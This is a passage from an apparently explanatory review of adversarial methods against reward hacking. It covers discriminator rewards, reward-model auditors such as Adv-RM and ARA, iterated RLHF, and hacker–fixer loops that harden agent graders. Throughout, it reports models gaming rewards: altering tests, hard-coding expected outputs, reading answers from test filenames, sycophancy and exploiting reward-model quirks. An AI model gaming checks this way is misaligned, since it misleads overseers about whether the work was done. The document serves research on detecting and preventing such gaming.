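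Removing the discriminator's reasoning cut the smallest model's DeepMath accuracy from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the level of supervised fine-tuning. The discriminator then declared a tie every time, because a discriminator that can't tell two answers apart gets a higher reward for declaring a tie than for guessing. Every policy answer then gets the same reward, and learning stops. Accuracy fell to 38.6% without the tie option and to 36.9% when the discriminator judged answers singly instead of in pairs.

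The discriminator is also useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers per problem and used the discriminator to pick one in a knockout tournament, which raised DeepMath accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. Each RARO training step took 15% to 32% longer than an RLVR step, and on Countdown RARO also needed more steps to reach similar accuracy.

### When the discriminator learns style instead of quality

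The easiest difference for a discriminator to detect may have nothing to do with quality. If the generator opens every solution with "Let's think" and the expert never does, the discriminator can separate the two perfectly from that phrase alone. The generator will eventually drop the phrase without having improved its reasoning, and the discriminator will then learn to detect another habit.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that a discriminator given the full text of short stories relied heavily on length, so the stories grew and shrank as generator and discriminator reacted to each other. They then had a separate language model summarise each story's plot, style, tone and similar attributes, and gave the discriminator only the summaries to compare. Training became steadier, and the stories scored higher with the judge that supplied the other part of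 the reward. However, the discriminator cannot detect anything the summary leaves out, so the developer has to know in advance which features matter.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) changes the labels instead. Its method, R-AIRL, puts both expert and policy text on each side of the comparison.

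| | Expert text | Policy text |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled good** | Original expert solutions | Solutions whose final answer agrees with the expert's |
| **Labelled bad** | Expert solutions with errors inserted | Solutions whose final answer disagrees with the expert's |

"Let's think" now appears under both labels, so the phrase alone no longer determines the label. The corrupted expert solutions do the same for the expert's habits, because they keep the expert's style but contain faulty reasoning. However, the shortcut doesn't disappear completely. If the policy gets 30% of its answers right, 70% of the solutions that open with "Let's think" still carry the bad label. The phrase becomes less informative only as the policy's accuracy approaches 50%, and above 50% it predicts the good label.

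R-AIRL's discriminator can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the end of a solution. Fanconi and colleagues compared all three versions with supervised fine-tuning. They tested three models on grade-school mathematics, medical reasoning and a broad science test. The best of the three versions beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject. This comparison somewhat favors R-AIRL, because it had three attempts in each case and supervised fine-tuning had one.

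Scoring only the end worked best in seven of the nine. With one 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, it reached 85.8%, compared with 70.1% for supervised fine-tuning and 38.4% for scoring every token. More detailed feedback therefore isn't always a better training signal, but it can help locate mistakes. R-AIRL's rewards identified where the reasoning failed with up to 86.1% accuracy. Using the learned reward to choose among 16 sampled solutions raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points.

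These comparisons test R-AIRL as a whole, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the mixed labels. The labels depend on comparing a final answer with an expert's correct one, as a simple mathematics verifier does, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as free of verifiers. This labelling suits tasks with short final answers. Two good essays on the same question seldom agree in any way that a program could check, so for essays the developer would need another way to decide which of the policy's texts to label as good.

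Reasoning discriminators may have the same problem, even though they explain their judgments in writing. Cai and colleagues found it hard to extract a stable set of criteria from these explanations, and said that the discriminator might prefer very different answers at different points in training.

### Adding a correctness check

Damani and colleagues start from tasks that do have a verifier, but one that misses part of what people want. A bug fix can pass every test and still annoy a programmer by rewriting the whole file. Their method, VARL, multiplies the two signals:

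reward = (1 if the output passes the verifier, otherwise 0) × D(output)

D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the output. A failed fix gets no reward, however human it looks. With the best discriminator, a passing fix gets a reward of 0.5 if it is equally common in human and generated work, and 0.09 if it is ten times as common in generated work. The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass, so it can't succeed just by spotting wrong answers.

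The multiplication rules out some of the usual ways of turning D into a reward. Under ln D − ln(1 − D), a correct fix with D = 0.2 would earn −1.39, less than the zero for a fix that fails. The reward −ln(1 − D) is never negative, but it has no upper limit, so a few outputs with D close to 1 could dominate an update. D itself stays between 0 and 1. With the best discriminator, the average reward becomes

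pass rate × (½ − ¼Δ)

where Δ measures the distance between the human outputs and the generator's correct ones. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they don't overlap. The generator can therefore earn more by being right more often or by making its correct outputs more like human ones.

On 500 held-out Python bugs, VARL raised the share of successful fixes from 50% to 65%, about as much as RLVR did. The VARL model's edits were about as small as those of human programmers, while the RLVR model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. Training on the discriminator's reward alone produced small edits but did not improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues reason that the human examples show small edits directly but only imply correctness. A discriminator can therefore learn to recognize small edits without learning to recognize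 correct fixes, which is a good reason to keep a verifier wherever one exists.

The discriminator can also compensate for a weak verifier. In a variant of Countdown, the model had to return both a solution file and the test file that would check it, so it could pass by altering the test. A model trained with RLVR soon did this and stopped solving the arithmetic problem. The share of hacked outputs stayed above 96% even with KL penalties of two strengths. A hacked answer can repeat most of the tokens that the starting model would have written, so its KL divergence stays small. With VARL, the share was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Hacking appeared around step 30 but then declined, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it.

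Multiplying the two signals was important here. If the discriminator gives a hacked answer D = 0.02, adding the signals produces a reward of 1.02, more than an honest failure can earn, while multiplying them produces 0.02. Adding worked about as well where human-like edits and passing tests were correlated, as in the bug-fixing task.

The theory doesn't guarantee a figure as low as 1%. Another AI model wrote the reference solutions in this experiment, and about 10% of them contained the same kind of hack. A generator that matched them exactly would have hacked at a similar rate, but training evidently didn't reach that point. Developers who use this method against reward hacking should therefore remove hacks from the references rather than rely on training to stop short of an exact match.

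### A realism reward for musical accompaniment

The task reward can also be another learned model, with its own errors. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords to a live melody without knowing which notes will come next. Its main reward came from networks trained to distinguish matching melodies and chords from mismatched ones. Reinforcement learning on this reward produced accompaniment that fitted the melody but kept repeating a few safe chords. Neither a KL penalty nor a rule against playing the same chord more than four times in a row prevented this.

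Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that compares the model's chord sequences with those in collections of pop and folk songs, and gave the policy −ln(1 − D) as a "realism" reward on top of the coherence reward. The discriminator receives the chords without the melody, so it can penalise a dull sequence but can't detect chords that clash with the melody. The coherence reward is responsible for penalising those clashes.

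The coherence score is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord being played. Diversity is measured with the Vendi Score, which uses the similarity between sequences to estimate how many distinct patterns a set contains. On held-out melodies, including some from a collection not used in training, the model trained only on song data was varied but often clashed with the melody. The models trained on coherence were harmonious but repetitive. The model with the realism reward did well on both measures. An otherwise identical model without that reward lost the diversity, which is good evidence that the discriminator was responsible for it.

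Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems, in varying order and without knowing which was which. They improvised, changed key partway through, and rated each system on a five-point scale. The model with the realism reward got the highest average ratings for how well its harmony matched, how quickly it adapted, and how much control the player felt. Its lead over ReaLchords, an earlier system trained on coherence rewards, was statistically significant for adaptation and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

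The user study gives weaker evidence about the cause than the simulations do. ReaLchords also had less training data and lacked the new model's bonus for varied output, and the musicians did not try the version that differed only in the realism reward. The study does show that players noticed the difference in practice. Simulation results alone could have been misleading, since the model trained only on song data looked strongest with a simulated partner but lost that advantage with people.

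### Doing better than the references

Comparing answers in pairs still penalizes outputs that are better than any reference. RARO's discriminator is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, whether or not that answer is better, so a policy that began to write better poems than the experts would lose reward for improving.

The results so far are mostly below this limit. RARO's poems won 25% of comparisons with the originals, and VARL's stories, whose reward included a judge's preference, won 22%, where 50% would be parity. But GAD's largest student scored above its teacher on all four sets of prompts, by 0.4 points on the main one and by up to 1.7 on the others. These differences are small and come from a single AI judge, and the student's longer answers may account for some of them.

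A model can still improve greatly without surpassing its references, and on problems with a definite answer it may not need to surpass them. All the expert solutions in RARO's Countdown task were correct, so a policy that matched them would solve every problem that GPT-5 had solved. The policy learned a way of searching for solutions that it could use on new problems.

A verifier or task reward partly lifts this limit because it rewards correct answers even where the references are wrong or missing. A generator can then become right more often than the people or models it learned from. But VARL's multiplied reward still ties the way the generator answers to the references, so a correct answer reached by an unfamiliar method would receive almost no reward. That is useful if unfamiliar solutions are likely to be hacks or hard to maintain, but it makes discovering something new harder.

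## Searching for errors in a learned reward model

Developers who have neither good reference answers nor a program that can check for success usually rely on a reward model trained on human preferences. Several research groups have tried to find the reward model's errors before the policy exploits them, by searching for bad answers that the model scores highly.

High-scoring answers are easy to find, because any policy trained on the reward model produces them, but it is harder to tell which ones are bad. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for three times the optimal duration and looked for answers that the reward model ranked wrongly. Fewer than one in ten attempts succeeded. The policy's answers were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting, so a developer who labelled them all as bad would have taught the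 reward model to penalise good answers.

Amodei and colleagues' original proposal left this decision to human labellers. Bukharin and colleagues considered that too expensive and difficult, so their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model instead. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial reward auditing (ARA), which looks inside the reward model for high scores that don't fit the pattern of human preferences. Other developers pay for new labels and repeat the whole process of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) several times. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulates this.

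| Method | Sign that a high-scoring answer is bad | New preference labels | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | A second reward model gives it a very low score | None | Errors that both reward models make |
| ARA | It outscores the human-preferred answer, and the reward model's activations suggest a different reason | None | Errors that the preference data itself rewards |
| Iterated RLHF | A labeller prefers another answer | Every round | Faults that labellers overlook, or that the policy has not yet produced |

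### Adv-RM: disagreement between two reward models

Adv-RM uses two reward models, with scores scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. R₁ is the target of the attack and R₂ gives the second opinion. The adversary is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward for an answer is

- R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above a threshold T;
- R₁ minus a large constant, otherwise.

T is the average score that R₁ gives the starting model's answers to the same prompt. The constant ensures that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it.

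The weight λ can change which answer the adversary favours. Suppose T is 0, and one answer scores 4 from R₁ and 1 from R₂, while another scores 0.5 and −2. With λ = 1, the adversary's reward is 3 for the first answer and 2.5 for the second, so it would favour an answer that both reward models score above average. With λ = 10, the rewards are −6 and 20.5, so it would favour the second. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12, which in effect make the adversary look for the answer R₂ scores lowest among those R₁ scores above average. In a simulated test, equal weights cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

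The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train the adversary, starting from an ordinary chatbot model, and collect the answers it writes along the way.
2. Keep an answer only if R₁ scores it above T and its value of R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model. If those values follow a normal distribution, about one ordinary answer in 40 would pass the second test.
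3. Pair each remaining answer with one of the starting model's better answers to the same prompt, and label the starting model's answer as the winner.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model and repeat. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

No person checks the labels in step 3, so they are only as accurate as the attack. Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement is a good enough substitute for a label, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. Among the starting model's answers, the correlation between R₁ − λR₂ and the gold score was −0.05, so disagreement was almost useless as a guide to quality. Among the adversary's answers, the correlation was −0.70. Extreme disagreement is therefore good evidence of a serious failure, but penalising every disagreement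 during training would mostly add noise.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models. They asked four annotators, who did not know which method had produced which answer, whether the adversary's answers were really worse. They also asked Llama 405B, a large open language model, the same question.

| Reward model | Weakness found | Attacks confirmed by annotators | Attacks confirmed by Llama 405B |
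|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | High scores for repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | High scores for long texts with gibberish in the middle | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | High scores for answers without punctuation | 79% | 82% |

The 24% in the second row suggests that an AI judge can be a poor outside check. Bukharin and colleagues point out that adversarial answers may fool judge models too. A developer who kept only the attacks that Llama 405B confirmed would have thrown away most of the real ones.

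Retraining delayed reward hacking. In tests with 8-billion-parameter reward models, policies trained on the Adv-RM version kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. In the simulation, the best gold score a policy reached rose only slightly, so the main benefit is that policies can train longer before they get worse. Retraining tripled the compute, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse, probably because the adversary's answers are too similar to one another.

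The attack's failure after two rounds shows only that the reward model can resist this particular adversary. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports that current adversarial training often fails to generalise from one kind of attack to another.

Adv-RM also steers away from errors that both reward models learned from shared data, and more rounds won't fix this. Suppose annotators tended to choose flattering answers, and both models learned this preference. A flattering but useless answer then scores high on both, so R₁ − λR₂ is strongly negative and the adversary learns to avoid flattery.

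### ARA: detecting exploits from the reward model's activations

ARA tries to catch some of these shared errors. It leaves the reward model frozen from start to finish and trains a small network, the Auditor, to recognise answers that the reward model overrates. In the first stage, the Auditor trains against a language model called the Hacker, which maximises

average of (R + 0.5 × ln A) − 0.1 × KL(Hacker ‖ starting model)

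R is the reward model's score, and A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. An answer with A = 0.9 loses 0.05 points, while one with A = 0.1 loses 1.15. The Hacker therefore earns the most from answers with both a high R and a high A. An update schedule, a buffer of past exploits and a slowly changing copy of the Auditor keep the two networks in balance.

The Auditor takes as input the reward model's last-layer activations, a list of 4,096 numbers that the reward model normally reduces to a single score. Two answers with the same score can have very different activations, so the list can contain evidence that the score leaves out.

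To learn from these activations, the Auditor needs examples of both kinds. For genuine answers, Beigi and colleagues used human-preferred answers from the original data that also did well on task-specific measures of quality. For exploits they used the Hacker's answers, but some of those are good. They selected the suspicious ones with the score

S = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the human-preferred one, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. It is zero if the Hacker's answer doesn't outscore the preferred one. C compares two directions in activation space, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and one from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

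Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 3 and the Hacker's answer 5. Then G is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred answer does, and S is 0.1. If C is 0.2, the high score seems to come from something else, and S is 0.8.

Under this reasoning, a good but unusual answer may look like an exploit, and flattery may look genuine if annotators rewarded it. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that ARA may miss failures that follow the preference direction or come from faults in the preference data. ARA therefore catches some of the failures that Adv-RM misses, but not all of them.

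The preference direction also contributes less than the formula suggests. Beigi and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that the Auditor scores a random genuine answer higher than a random exploit, where 0.5 is chance. The full formula gave an average AUC of 0.82, G alone gave 0.78, and using the Hacker's answers without selection gave 0.74. Most of the signal therefore comes from knowing that a model trained to cheat wrote the answer and that it outscored a human favourite. This is reasonable evidence of an exploit where high scores usually mean cheating, as they did among the high-scoring programming answers that Beigi and colleagues examined, of which 303 were exploits and 2 were genuine. It would be much less reliable for the kind of over-trained policy that Bukharin and colleagues studied, whose high-scoring answers were often good.

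### The gated reward and its results

In the second stage, a new policy starts from the original model and trains on a gated reward,

R × A^γ

where γ sets how strictly the gate treats doubtful answers. Beigi and colleagues used γ = 2 for flattery and length, and γ = 3 for code.

They also compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits that had similarly high rewards. The average reward was 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits, so the reward model barely distinguished them. The Auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. With γ = 2, an answer with the average genuine values gets 0.91 × 0.89² = 0.72, and one with the average exploit values gets 0.89 × 0.21² = 0.04. The genuine answer's reward is now about 18 times the exploit's, where before it was only 2% higher.

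The formula works only for positive rewards. If the reward model gave a bad answer −1, an Auditor estimate of 0.2 would raise its reward to −0.04, and the policy would gain by making its bad answers look more suspicious. Developers whose reward models produce negative scores would have to shift or rescale those scores first.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy rate measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming means hard-coding the expected outputs or manipulating the tests. The column "Retrained on Hacker's answers" shows the results when Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers instead of using an Auditor.

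| | Starting model | Plain PPO | Adv-RM | Retrained on Hacker's answers | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Held-out coding problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

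ARA removed nearly all the sycophancy that PPO had added and kept nearly all the gain in helpfulness. It was less successful with code, where the final policy still gamed the tests almost five times as often as the starting model. The comparison with Adv-RM is somewhat biased towards ARA, because Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker and an Auditor for each type of failure, whereas Adv-RM looks for errors of any type. However, a single version of ARA trained on all three types did almost as well as the specialised ones.

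Reward hacking itself also spread between tasks. A Hacker trained only to game code saw its sycophancy rate rise from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in its training rewarded agreement with users. Developers who patch one exploit at a time may therefore underestimate the damage each one does.

### Whether the Auditor can stay frozen

The Auditor stops learning when the second stage begins. Beigi and colleagues argue that it can withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training because it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it. They add that freezing the Auditor keeps the reward stable. Their results only partly support the first argument.

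Training also pushes the final policy to evade the Auditor, since A is part of its reward. With γ = 2, an exploit that raises A from 0.2 to 0.4 without changing R quadruples the reward. The policy's KL penalty is half the Hacker's, so it can move further from the starting model for the same total penalty, but its learning rate is also half as high. One experiment suggests that the pressure is milder. When Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker on the gated reward, its yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44, because good answers also score well under the gated reward. But 0.44 is still a substantial yield for an objective meant to remove the benefit of exploits.

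The Auditor also makes mistakes that a policy could learn to exploit. Among high-scoring answers, it misclassified between 4% and 9%, depending on the task and the type of error. (The average AUC of 0.82 presumably comes from a harder test, since error rates this low imply an AUC of at least 0.85.) A policy that writes many thousands of answers will produce some exploits that pass the gate, and each policy update makes those more likely. Exploits of a new type would pass more easily, since Auditors trained on sycophancy or length had AUCs of only 0.58 and 0.55 on code gaming, barely better than chance.

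In the training runs that Beigi and colleagues report, true performance kept improving or stayed in step with the reward, so the frozen Auditor was good enough for that amount of training, but it is unclear whether it would hold up for longer. They call retraining the reward model a "one-time fix" that a policy can eventually get around, but a frozen Auditor is also a one-time fix, because it checks every answer without learning from any of them. Its advantage may instead come from using the activations directly and from multiplication, which can remove almost the whole reward. The obvious test would be to let the Auditor keep learning in the second stage, but their ablations don't include it.

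### Fresh labels in every round

In each round of iterated RLHF, developers collect preferences between the current policy's answers and train a new reward model before optimising again. If the policy has learned to exploit the old reward model, its exploits appear among the answers that labellers see next, so developers don't have to guess which answers are bad or use a separate adversary to find them.

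Wolf and colleagues measured how well this works over four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model and labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts per round. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy moved far enough from its starting point, and fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model each round kept a positive gold score even at high divergences, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version tested.

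Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far gave the best results. By the fourth round, the reward model trained this way had four times as much data as the first one, so part of its advantage may be due to quantity alone. But reward models trained only on the latest round's labels had no more data than the first one and still did much better. This is good evidence that fresh labels help because they cover what the policy is currently doing. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, at least with the smallest models.

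The plateau fits Gao and colleagues' estimate that each further retraining adds less, but it doesn't test that estimate directly. The estimate assumes that the policy continues from where it stopped, which was the worst option in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

They compared three starting points for the policy in each round:

- Restarting from the original model was the most reliable, since it discards any bad habits along with the policy that learned them. The drawback is that it also discards useful progress.
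- Continuing from the latest policy often failed. After the policy had overoptimised again in the second round, its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward models had improved. Its answers had become less varied, which left little for further training to select from.
- Starting from a weighted average of the latest policy and that policy's own starting point led to steady improvement on average. It worked better with the larger reward models, but some badly overoptimised policies never recovered.

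Switching to a better evaluator does not necessarily fix a policy that has learned to exploit a worse one. This matters for every method that updates the evaluator during training, because the policy normally keeps what it learned from the earlier version.

The simulation probably makes iterated RLHF look more effective than it is in one respect. A gold model applies the same standard to every pair by definition, whereas people get tired, disagree and overlook well-hidden faults. If labellers prefer a convincing but wrong answer, the next reward model will learn to score it higher too.

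### Ordinary answers, reasoning slices and corrupted steps

An adversary doesn't have to write bizarre answers to be useful. In *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), an early attempt to update a reward model without new preference labels, the policy simply produces its normal answers. As with GAD's discriminator, the reward model learns to rank a reference answer, here called "golden", above the policy's answer to the same prompt. Its loss also includes the original human preferences:

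loss(golden answers over policy's answers) + β × loss(human preferences)

The second term helps keep the reward model from learning only to recognise where an answer came from. The developers needed a large β to prevent overfitting because golden answers are expensive to write and there are few of them. The first term still penalises answers better than the reference, as a discriminator does.

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to mathematics. A program cuts the generator's reasoning into slices of at most about 320 tokens, and a discriminator judges whether each slice is sound. The generator's reward is 1 for a correct final answer plus the share of its slices that the discriminator accepts, so a wrong solution with mostly sound reasoning still earns some reward. The discriminator earns reward for distinguishing the generator's slices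 from reference slices, and for judgements that agree with whether the final answer was right. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 54.0% to 61.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 43.7% to 53.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model. However, the final answer is only a rough check on the reasoning, since a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step.

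*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains an adversary to find errors in a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. The adversary takes a correct step from a worked solution and rewrites it so that it is wrong but still looks right. Its reward is 1 if the process reward model accepts the faulty step, 0 if the model rejects it, and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. A program determines whether the step is wrong by comparing it with the original, for example by checking whether the two expressions are equivalent or give different numbers. Because the original step is known to be correct, this comparison can label the adversary's output without a person or a second reward model.

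The adversary's errors became subtler during training. In a problem about rolling a die, an early version miscounted the odd numbers. A later version averaged two probabilities without weighting them, although one case was twice as likely as the other. Juneja and colleagues also used the resulting process reward model as the reward when training a 12-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The trained model solved 86.8% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 80.0% when the reward depended only on the final answer.

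Even so, the process reward model accepted some solutions that applied a theorem when its conditions weren't met. In one case, a solver used a test for alternating series on a series whose signs don't alternate with every term. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their adversary was too small to produce errors of this type, which would have left the process reward model with few examples to learn from. Enlarging the adversary from 8 to 13 billion parameters helped more than enlarging the process reward model by the same amount.

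## Patching coded graders

A coded grader is ordinary program code, so developers can fix an error by editing the line that causes it, which they can't do with a reward model because it has no such line. They can also have AI models look for the grader's weaknesses and write the corrections.

### Passing a task without doing it

Agents are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Developers use code to reward them because it can score thousands of attempts with little compute. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers usually build software tasks. They take a public project, find a reported bug that somebody later fixed, and reset the project to its state before the fix. The agent gets the bug report, and its reward depends on hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

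Such tests examine the final state of the files and cover only the behaviour their writers thought to check. An agent can therefore pass by altering the tests or by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. It can also copy the published fix if the project's history still contains it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 60 of its training environments gave the agent some form of the reference answer, most often through feedback messages.

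In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), three leading models tried to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks for agents. Without seeing the graders' code, they succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. One task was to write a program that diagnoses failing disks from raw data, and the agent's program took the diagnosis from the names of the test files. A follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports successful cheating on 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. Both papers report the same three models and the same 3,632 successful attacks, so the difference probably comes from how they counted tasks.

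### The hacker–fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues' method uses three AI agents and trains none of them, unlike ARA, whose Hacker and Auditor both learn. Only the task's files change, mainly the grader's code. Each round has three steps:

1. The hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts and sees summaries of those that failed.
2. The fixer reads the record of a successful attack and edits the grader to block it. If the hacker actually solved the task, the fixer can say so and leave the grader alone.
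3. The solver attempts the task honestly under the edited grader. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the system discards the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The hacker then attacks the new grader, and the loop repeats for up to ten rounds. It stops early if all three attacks in a round fail, although that shows only that this hacker found no more exploits.

An invented example shows why the solver is necessary. The task is to write a program that prints the average of the numbers in a file. The grader runs the program on one file and checks that it prints the correct average, 12.5. The hacker submits a program that prints 12.5 whatever the file contains. The fixer bans the number 12.5 from the code, so the hacker submits a program that prints the result of 25 divided by 2. The fixer then requires the program to add up the numbers in a loop, as the reference solution does.

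| Grader | Always prints 12.5 | Always prints 25 ÷ 2 | Correct, with a loop | Correct, with a library function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bans "12.5" in the code | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Requires a loop | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Tries several new files | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The third grader blocks both exploits but rejects a correct program that uses a ready-made averaging function. A hacker and fixer working without a solver have no reason to notice, since a grader that rejects everything blocks every exploit. Rerunning the reference solution doesn't reveal the mistake, because that solution contains a loop and passes. A solver that uses the library function would fail and expose the mistake. The fixer could then write the last grader in the table, which tests what the program does instead of how it is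 written.

Checking a patch against one solver attempt can still miss the problem. If 60% of honest solutions use a loop, the bad patch passes that check 60% of the time. A generator trained on that grader would get no reward for a valid method and would learn to avoid it.

Zhong and colleagues ran into this problem on KernelBench, a benchmark that asks for faster programs for graphics processors (GPUs). To save computation, they checked patches only against the reference solution. The fixer blocked a standard way of compiling GPU code that the task instructions demonstrated but the reference solution did not use. The final grader stopped every attack in the evaluation but also rejected every legitimate solution. They then showed the fixer one rejected solution and had it relax the checks that had caused the rejection. Legitimate solutions passed again, and the attacks still failed.

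### Exploit rates and false rejections

In the main experiments, Gemini 3 Flash acted as both hacker and fixer. Stronger models then attacked the hardened graders without seeing their code. Some attackers received descriptions of published exploits, and the rest had to find their own. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. The KernelBench results use the relaxed grader.

| Benchmark and test | Before | After |
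|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: published exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench: own attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench: own attacks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench: honest attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench: published exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench: own attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench: honest attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 65% |

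The KernelBench zeros are less conclusive than they look. Zhong and colleagues tested only one task, because all the tasks share a grader, and they collected the attacks once and rescored them against each new version of the grader. Rescoring the same attacks is reasonable if attackers get no feedback, but a policy in training gets its reward and can change its next attempt.

Terminal Bench, a collection of varied command-line tasks, is a harder test. Even with a solver in the loop, honest attempts at its 77 tasks passed 11 percentage points less often after hardening. In one task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a check against the reference's calculations, which rejected honest solutions that had modified the formula. Some exploits can't be blocked by editing the grader. One task requires the agent to overwrite a file securely before deleting it, but inside the test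 environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

Zhong and colleagues estimate that all their hardening runs, comparisons and evaluations cost about $5,000 in model usage. The main KernelBench experiments also used eight GPUs for about 48 hours.

They added two things to the basic loop, letting the hacker read the grader's code and letting fixers working on different tasks share patches. Sharing worked especially well on KernelBench, where the final grader for the tested task contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own. On Terminal Bench, the two additions compare as follows.

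| Terminal Bench | Original | Shared patches only | Access to grader's code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published exploits that succeed | 51.6% | 56.2% | 45.9% | 39.5% |
| Attackers' own exploits that succeed | 42.3% | 22.3% | 24.0% | 16.9% |
| Honest attempts that pass | 79.2% | 77.0% | 72.6% | 64.8% |

The original rates differ slightly from those above because they combine several runs. Using both additions blocked the most attacks but caused the largest fall in honest passes. Shared patches alone did not stop the published exploits, and may have helped them by adding code that an attacker could abuse. Sharing can also spread mistakes. During the KernelBench run, one fixer noticed the ban on the standard compiling method and narrowed it, but the broad version was copied back from other tasks in the next rounds.

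### Hardening against a stronger model

Developers want graders that will withstand the next model as well as the current one. Zeng and colleagues tested whether a weak hacker can make up for its lack of skill by reading the grader's code. They used GPT-5.6-Luna as both hacker and fixer on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, then attacked the patched graders with three stronger models that had played neither role: GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

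Before the loop begins, their system moves the grader into a clean environment and copies over only the files it needs to examine, so the grader can no longer run altered programs that an agent left behind. The loop also checks patches more strictly than the earlier work did. A reviewing model must confirm that the patch preserves the task, saved legitimate solutions must pass again, and a new solver must succeed without hints.

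| Claude Opus 5 on Terminal Bench, share of attempts | Original | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own attacks that succeed | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with published exploits that succeed | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the grader's code that succeed | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that pass | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

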